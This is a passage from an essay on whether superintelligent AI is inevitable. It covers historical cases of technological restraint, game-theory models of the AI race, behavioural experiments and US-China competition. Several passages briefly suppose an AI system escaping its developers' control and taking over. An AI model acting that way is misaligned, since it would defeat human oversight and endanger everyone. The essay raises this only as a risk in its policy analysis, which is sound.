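Frequent simultaneous inventions also don't show that people make every invention as soon as it becomes possible. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared inventors to 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two men will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, and three men in about 61. These figures are close to those for 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had collected, of which 179 were doubles and 51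 were triples. But in the same model, nobody touches about 368 of the apples. If invention works anything like this, simultaneous inventions can be common even when more than a third of possible inventions go unmade for a time. Somebody may still make them later, so the model is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture.

According to Dafoe, a breakthrough in AI tends to happen within a certain window of time. Some of the basic ideas behind neural networks are decades old, but they achieved little until computing power became cheap enough. A breakthrough is also unlikely to come very late, because computing eventually becomes so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment and stumble on it. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar pattern for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They infer from chip sales that the computing power needed to train it became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI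 did so.

This is good evidence that AI companies move quickly when they can. But no doctoral student can train a frontier model today. While that takes a huge investment, only a few organisations can be the "someone" who will build it anyway, and their decisions affect when it is built. Dafoe's reasoning supports inevitability best at some later time, when many people could afford to try. Amodei's simple recipe has the same limitation, since its ingredients are very expensive. He dated the inevitability of powerful AI to the invention of the transistor in 1947. Almost eighty years later it still did not exist, and nobody could have worked out from the transistor alone whether it would take sixty years or a hundred and sixty.

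The order of inventions matters as well as the date. Bostrom wrote that the results of technological completion may depend on which technologies come first, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. His conjecture presumably covers reliable alignment too, if that is possible. Someone could therefore fully accept the conjecture and still want a very long pause, so that alignment comes before superintelligence.

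Competition does not determine when a technology arrives either. Japan's neighbours and rivals left it alone for two centuries, largely because it was an island. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now has more of a common culture, both of which can change the pressure on states. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bases an objection to Mechanize on a similar point. He grants that humanity is badly coordinated now, but argues that a determinist has to assume it will stay that way. He sees a trend towards acting more deliberately on a large scale.

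Dafoe's mechanism is also hard to apply to the technology that people at the frontier companies fear. Competition favours technologies that give their owners an advantage, and an AI that escapes its owner's control and takes over gives the owner none. If everyone could foresee this, competition would push them away from building it. But such an AI might be very useful until it escaped, in which case competition would favour building it. So a determinist about superintelligence has to assume that the danger will stay hard to see, or that leaders will take the risk anyway.

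### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, when most people who worried about AI still dismissed the idea of slowing it. She objected that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time, usually without thinking of it as radical. One of her examples is an American rule that kept vaccines against group A streptococcus out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, though the bacterium kills around half a million people a year. Her other examples include genetic engineering, nuclear power and human cloning. These cases differ a great deal in what people gave up and for how long, so they need to be examined separately.

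**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium as universally observed.

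Biologists held back from some genetic engineering experiments for about seven months, though no law required it. It helped that there were few of them, that they mostly knew one another, and that hardly anybody was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, the first big company based on it, started in 1976. The following year, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before federal officials had certified it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a comment on Amodei's September 2026 proposal, cites Asilomar as a precedent but warns that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". In any case, Asilomar is a precedent for pausing a technology and then controlling its pace, since nobody there wanted to give up genetic engineering and the work continued.

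Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and many governments soon banned human cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that a determined team could overcome the biological obstacles to cloning a person. Yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. People have held back partly out of moral disgust and partly because many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. Cloning a person would also bring little benefit. Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparent counterexample to their thesis, but argue that it has been feasible for only about one human generation and that any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear.

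Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos in a way that their descendants inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy, and scientists at an international summit in 2015 called doing so irresponsible for the time being. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case can be taken as proof that somebody will always defect, but it also suggests that a norm can keep a practice rare after one person breaks it, since no wave of imitators followed. Keeping a practice rare is not enough if a single defection would be a catastrophe, as many people fear with superintelligence.

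President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, reasoning that the weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

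This is the most worrying precedent for anyone who hopes for a treaty on AI. A superpower cheated on a large scale for about two decades, and the treaty gave other countries no way to catch it. But the United States does seem to have held back, which conflicts with the idea that a great power must build whatever its rival might be building. Restraint was probably easier for the United States because it had another deterrent.

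Early attempts to restrain nuclear weapons failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission results secret, but a team in Paris published. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons people have drawn for AI, reports that many see the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The review also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rival teams would therefore stay close behind, and a leading team that planned to do its safety work at the last minute would have little time for it.

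Later efforts did better. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after people grew alarmed at radioactive fallout. France and China kept testing in the open air, but both had stopped by the end of 1980. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force, yet from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country that tested. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even in the 2020s only nine had them.

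Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons didn't, although Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example of a technology too powerful to resist, because "many countries developed" them. Nobody prevented the first bomb, which the United States built during a war for fear that Germany would build one. Governments then slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, but that success is less reassuring about AI if the first superintelligence is the dangerous one.

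The United States Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973 because of the noise. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it and it had no successor. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and at least one company is trying to bring supersonic travel back. The gap of more than twenty years is weak evidence that people chose to give up a technology they wanted, because the planes burned a great deal of fuel and few people could afford the tickets.

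AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. It has investigated three. The first is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, estimates that this could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research. The second is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month, but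 nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

### What made restraint last

Four features recur in these cases. Few people could make the technology, others could tell when they did, it offered little profit or power, and many people found it repugnant. No case fully has all four, and frontier AI has them only in part.

| | Few producers | Visible activity | Profit or power at stake | Shared revulsion | Result |
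|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly, through publication | Little at first | No, but shared caution | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Human cloning, germline editing | Fairly few | Embryos no, children more so | Little | Strong | No known clone; He's edited babies |
| Biological weapons | Few states | No | Doubtful | Strong | Treaty, with massive Soviet cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | Few states | Plants and tests, mostly | Very high | Partial | First bomb not prevented; slow spread |
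| Supersonic airliners | Very few | Yes | Usually a loss | No, but complaints about noise | Decades without one |
| Frontier AI | Few for now | Data centres yes, their use less so | Very high | Weak | Undecided |

Frontier AI still has few producers, partly because few companies can make the chips, but its development is harder to detect. AI Impacts points out that inspectors would soon notice somebody building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

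The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were easily restrained is profit. Geoengineering would benefit society as a whole, but it's hard to see who would get paid for it, whereas a company that sells AI gets paid directly. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Nuclear weapons are the only case in the table with comparable stakes. The small number of producers and the visibility of their activity seem to have offset much of the temptation to build them, but restraint also took decades of inspections, threats and alliances.

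Revulsion may be the feature that changes fastest. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. A bad enough accident with AI could have a similar effect, and the attack on Hugging Face has already helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. But taboos can also disappear quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI, a large field in which many people have already invested their careers.

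It also notes that regulators get the blame when they approve something harmful but little credit when they approve something good, so a regulator with real power over AI might well be strict. It adds that when governments limited the building of nuclear plants, engineers learned less about how to build them cheaply, so limiting deployment also slowed development. This may not hold for AI, because a company could keep improving a model that it uses only in-house.

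Restricting AI as much as nuclear power has been restricted might not be enough. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so halving their number does about half as much good as banning them. If one AI system could endanger everyone, halving the number of companies trying to build it would help mainly by delaying it.

### Which cases get counted

Both sides draw their evidence from a skewed sample. Ogburn and Thomas's list of inventions could not include technologies that people might have made but never did. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint may be more common than people think, partly because technologies that never arrive are easy to overlook. If a government quietly drops a dangerous project, historians may find no record of it.

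Lists of technologies that people chose not to build can fill up with ones that nobody much wanted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes airships among the plausible cases it has not investigated, but airships mostly lost out to aeroplanes. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own three cases is whether anyone in particular was really tempted. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned much more by releasing its vaccine two months earlier. A secret programme can also look like restraint until someone exposes it. In 1985, a list of successes would probably have included Soviet compliance with the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating.

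Inevitability is also hard to test fairly, because a determinist can describe any ban that still holds as a delay. In its section-by-section reply to Mechanize, the Cosmos Institute calls the belief "more akin to faith than law". That is a bit unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who do say which technologies they mean. They think efforts at prevention will fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This is specific enough to be interesting, but few technologies qualify, and their examples other than nuclear weapons are odd. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries, and the United States failed to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. All of these technologies already existed, and others could copy them fairly cheaply. A leaked frontier model is like encryption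 software, but one that a company is still training in an enormous data centre has more in common with a nuclear reactor.

Nuclear proliferation is the case least open to either complaint. Governments clearly wanted the bomb, and abandoned weapons programmes tend to leave records. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards nuclear weapons and gave up, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. So states do not always build a powerful weapon once they can. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up under heavy pressure from the United States, which helped to protect them and already had the bomb. The countries best placed to apply such pressure over superintelligence are the ones closest to building it.

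## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Dafoe's version of determinism relies mainly on competition, so it matters what kind of competition the AI race is. People usually call it a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed this thought experiment in the 1950s, according to its newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both do it, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

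In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If the AI race works this way, people can sincerely fear AI and wish that everybody would slow down, and still serve their own interests best by racing.

Axios used the label in a 2026 article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

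These remarks cover only what happens if everybody slows down or if a single company slows down while the rest carry on. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would also race if all its rivals held back. None of the people Axios quotes says a company would do that. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", presumably would not want to race if the others held back.

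A player who prefers to hold back as long as the other does is in a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by making the same choice as the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back still does better by defecting.

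### How the size of the risk changes the game

Two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pace themselves. The payoffs are invented. Winning alone is worth 10, and if both pace, each gets 6. Losing to a rival who wins safely is worth −8. A catastrophe is worth −50 to each developer, whoever caused it. If both race, each wins half the time. Pacing carries no risk in this example, an assumption that favors pacing.

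Suppose first that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if one developer races and 3 per cent if both do. A developer who races alone has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8, and the one who paces has 0.98 × (−8) − 0.02 × 50 = −8.84. If both race, the race itself is worth 1 to each (the average of 10 and −8), so each has an expected payoff of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

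| Risk 2% or 3% | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −8.84, 8.8 |
| A races | 8.8, −8.84 | −0.53, −0.53 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (8.8 against 6) or races (−0.53 against −8.84). B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get −0.53, when each would get 6 if both paced.

Now raise the risk to 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, and change nothing else.

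| Risk 20% or 30% | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −16.4, −2 |
| A races | −2, −16.4 | −14.3, −14.3 |

If B races, A still does slightly better by racing too (−14.3 against −16.4). But if B paces, A now does better by pacing as well, because racing alone brings −2 instead of 6. This is a stag hunt, so both developers could pace indefinitely without either being tempted to race, or they could get stuck in a race that neither would gain by leaving on its own.

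With a risk of 40 per cent from one racer and 70 per cent from two, A does better by pacing whatever B does.

| Risk 40% or 70% | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −24.8, −14 |
| A races | −14, −24.8 | −34.7, −34.7 |

The first change, from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt, happens at a definite point. Let *p* be the risk from a single racer, *W* the value of winning, *S* the value of pacing together and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Racing against a rival who paces is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and pacing is worth *S*. So racing is better only if

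(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* > *S*, which means *p* < (*W* − *S*) / (*W* + *D*)

With the numbers above, the limit is 4/60, or about 6.7 per cent. Anyone who accepts these payoffs and thinks a lone racer's risk is higher than that should not want to race against a rival who is holding back.

Many estimates from people at frontier companies are well above 6.7 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent covers more than the *p* of the formula, but someone who did put *p* that high would have to value winning alone at about 25, four times as much as a shared success, to justify racing against a pacing rival with the other payoffs unchanged. They would have to value winning even more if they thought a catastrophe was much worse than −50, as many people would say human extinction is.

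The condition does not include the payoff for losing to the rival. Losing, however terrible, gives neither side a reason to race while the other is actually pacing.

So great fear fits badly with the claim that "we have no choice but to race". Someone who is very afraid and still races must be assuming that the rival will not pace, which could be false. But on these payoffs, someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent can correctly say that racing is the best reply to whatever the rival does.

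This conclusion depends on pacing being safe. If developers who pace together still run a 10 per cent risk, restraint is worth only 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.4 to each developer, and the limit on *p* rises from 6.7 to 16 per cent. People who think careful development is nearly as dangerous as hasty development therefore have less reason to hold back. They can also expect less benefit from a pause if superintelligence is built afterwards anyway.

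### What brings the race back

Even in a stag hunt, pacing is the better bet for a developer only if it is confident enough that its rival will pace too. The greater it thinks the risk is, the less confidence it needs. If the risk is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, A gains 8 by pacing if B paces and loses 2.1 by pacing if B races, so A needs to think there is at least a 21 per cent chance that B will pace. Just past the limit, at 7 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two, A would need to be 97 per cent sure.

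The two developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A believes the first table and B the second. A races whatever B does. B would rather pace, but it sees that A will race, and it estimates that racing too (−14.3) is slightly less bad than losing (−16.4). So both race, which B considers a terrible gamble even though it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If B instead believes the third table, it paces and A races alone. In both cases, one confident developer is enough to prevent joint restraint. The real situation is probably close to this, since about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk below 10 per cent, and Nadella did not sound worried at all.

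B's fear of A can have the same effect even if the two agree about AI. In the second table, suppose losing to the rival subtracts 40 from the payoff instead of 8, perhaps because the rival is a dictatorship that would never give up power. Pacing against a racer is now worth −42 and racing against one −25.5. Joint pacing remains stable, but A needs to be 67 per cent sure that B will pace before doing so itself, up from 21 per cent. The same change turns the third table, in which pacing was always best, back into a stag hunt. Amodei's worry that authoritarian countries could win is therefore a serious reason to distrust a slowdown, even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous.

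*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which a state's choice depends on two probabilities. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would therefore build, even though this puts everyone at risk. But if American restraint could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, the same state would choose not to build. The example takes China's behaviour as given, whereas in a stag hunt it depends partly on what China expects the United States to do.

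A's choice also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If B's race would create nearly all the risk alone, A adds very little by joining and gains a chance of winning. In the example, a lone racer creates a 40 per cent risk, and A would prefer to stay out only if a second racer raised it above about 51 per cent. With many racers, each may add only a small part of the total risk. By this reasoning, which is the replaceability argument again, the leaders of a small company can fear the danger and still see little point in dropping out.

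### Why racers cut corners

In the game described so far, developers choose only whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful they would be once they were racing, and much later work builds on its model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80 per cent chance that its AI works and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds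 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *µ* is the range of capability, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. If that comes to 1 or more, they choose complete safety. When *µ* = 2, capability can vary by twice as much as the head start a team gets from dropping every precaution, and two teams with maximum enmity are completely safe. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, because each is less likely to win and so loses less by cutting its own precautions. If the five teams are half as hostile, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

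More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For the same two hostile teams, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, about 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks. If capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind will also cut its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against many others.

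This complicates inspection because an inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping to an agreement may also reveal how close behind the rival is. An agreement to limit speed would have to let each side confirm that the other is complying without learning much about how close it is.

The model explains well why a race erodes safety, but it can't be used to tell whether there has to be a race, because every team takes part and none can decide to leave AI unbuilt. Enmity is also capped at 1, so a disaster is never worse than the victory of the most hated rival. Armstrong and colleagues say that enmity could go higher, with teams that would prefer a disaster. They don't consider the opposite preference, held by somebody who would much rather lose to a rival than see humanity die out, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

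### Newer models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The basic model assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk of acceleration, countries are more likely to accelerate. When the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite the report's title, whether the countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they believe, much as in the example above.

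Abraham and colleagues describe the trap as one that neither country can leave on its own, though both would gain by leaving together. This is true of a prisoner's dilemma and also of a stag hunt in which neither side cooperates, so the fact that two countries are stuck doesn't show which game they are playing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also considers risks that accumulate as development continues and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

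*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. One state may be ahead, and a catastrophe may be far worse than defeat. The paper finds four kinds of situation. In the first, both states race, and in the second, both pause. In the third, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. In the fourth, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

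Under their formulas, it takes little fear of catastrophe to leave the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, a safe defeat counts as zero, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. A mutual pause then becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if the other races. Most people would surely put extinction above the first figure, and many above the second.

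Things look worse when one state is ahead. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Executives at American companies who worry that a pause would hand the race to China have something like this in mind. Their worry makes sense if the laggard fears a catastrophe much less than coming second, but it doesn't follow from the rivalry alone.

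Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are moving towards a moratorium because governments and the public see AI as increasingly dangerous. Their evidence here is weaker, consisting mainly of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same work, they say that whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold is "a separate question".

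### Would a selfish state want to race?

According to the two most detailed cases against racing, it is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself and not about humanity in general.

Believers in a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a race threatens the winner in three ways. First, a rival that expects to be at America's mercy has reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related point, that an AI race could make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war. Second, if an AI can defeat a superpower's armed forces, a state that loses control of it faces the same danger as its enemies. Third, whoever controls such an AI would also have power over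 everybody else at home, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. They conclude that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

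The argument works well against people who want a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It is less effective against people who expect AI to bring money and gradual military gains, because they don't accept the assumption that makes racing so dangerous. The third threat also depends on whose interests count as the state's. An AI that gives a few people control of the country is a disaster for its citizens, but those few people might disagree, and they could be the ones deciding whether to race.

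For similar reasons, a game between states is an imperfect guide to one between companies. A company that loses the race may lose its business, which is hardly comparable to extinction. To treat the two as comparable, its leaders must also assume that the winner would be reckless or tyrannical. Without that assumption, a chief executive who fears AI has less reason than a president with the same fear to see a prisoner's dilemma.

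In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go through the game in four steps, changing one payoff at a time. They say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As believers in racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
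| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone no longer pays |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first change reflects several independent dangers: a takeover by AI with its own goals, tyranny by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a slow transfer of power to obedient machines. Alignment research would directly address only the danger of an AI takeover, and racing would leave less time for it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability.

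Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate everyone else. A state with the best AI might need to be far ahead to do that, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gained such a lead. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further, arguing that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner. If he is right, winning would bring a state little of the power it expected, and a state that understood this would have little reason to race even if no other state did.

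Oddly, the game in these tables changes only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of the prize, not when they add the dangers of racing. This is because they count the dangers only when both states race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI. If they had counted the dangers there too, as the worked example does, they could have arrived at a game other than the prisoner's dilemma without settling how useful AGI would be to a conqueror. They mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, but set this aside.

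Even in their last table, a state's best response to a rival that races is to race too, which fits badly with their claim that racing is in nobody's interest. They answer that no state is certain to race, and that each can influence the other. A state that starts racing persuades its rival that it must race too, and so helps create the opponent it feared. They don't say what a state should do if its rival would race no matter what. People who say "we have no choice" have this case in mind, so much of the disagreement is about what the American and Chinese governments want.

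### How people behave in experimental races

People may not play these games as the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. Each unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and brought a larger immediate payoff, but also raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

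The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither prediction. Players often made unsafe choices in every version of the game, even when those choices could lead to a 90 per cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied each other. In their fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round, other things being equal. People would behave roughly this way in a stag hunt, where each player has a reason to hold back if the other does. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind seemed to take more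 risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. Other teams need to repeat the work, because the researchers looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed.

The experiment also leaves out what people fear most about AI, that a superintelligence could escape control and endanger careful developers as much as careless ones. Unsafe players in the experiment endangered only themselves.

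The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments on climate cooperation, published in 2012 and 2014. Players in groups of ten decided how much of their money to contribute to averting a catastrophe. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was. But when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range, they contributed far too little and almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

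The reason is much the same as in the payoff tables. With a known threshold, a player who holds back money can cause disaster for the whole group, so each does better by contributing as long as the others do. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one player's contribution lowers the risk only slightly, and each is tempted to let the others contribute instead. An unknown threshold can therefore turn something like a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even when everyone dreads the disaster.

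Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it can escape human control, so AI developers are more like the groups that failed than those that succeeded. But the players risked only modest sums, and two governments that can talk, threaten and inspect may manage better than ten students. The later experiments also found that cooperation often recovered when the range was narrow enough. If this carries over to AI, knowing roughly where the danger begins would help developers hold back together, while an even more frightening account of the catastrophe might not help much.

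## Are the United States and China racing, and would either stop?

Whether a developer should race depends largely on what it expects its rival to do, and Americans usually name China as the rival. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the edge to China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Many people in Washington hold a stronger view, which Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, summarises in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. They believe that the two countries are in a decisive race to AGI, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible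 while denying China chips. Graylin agrees that the competition is real but thinks Washington partly misunderstands it.

The claim raises three factual questions: whether China is trying to be first to superintelligence, how close it is, and whether it would accept limits. The answers may not all support the claim. A country that wanted AI only for its factories would also keep developing it if the United States slowed down, but it might agree not to build superintelligence.

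### What China is trying to build

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, did set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to stress self-reliance and practical applications. In 2023 the Politburo had called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

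Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a US-China race to AGI for global dominance largely "a fiction" in his 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

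He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think the current approach to AI will probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. When the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that, in their view, matched the Western frontier, the government promoted the use of AI across the economy and did not start anything like a Manhattan Project. The government's response is probably their best evidence, because it shows what China did when it had a good opportunity to race.

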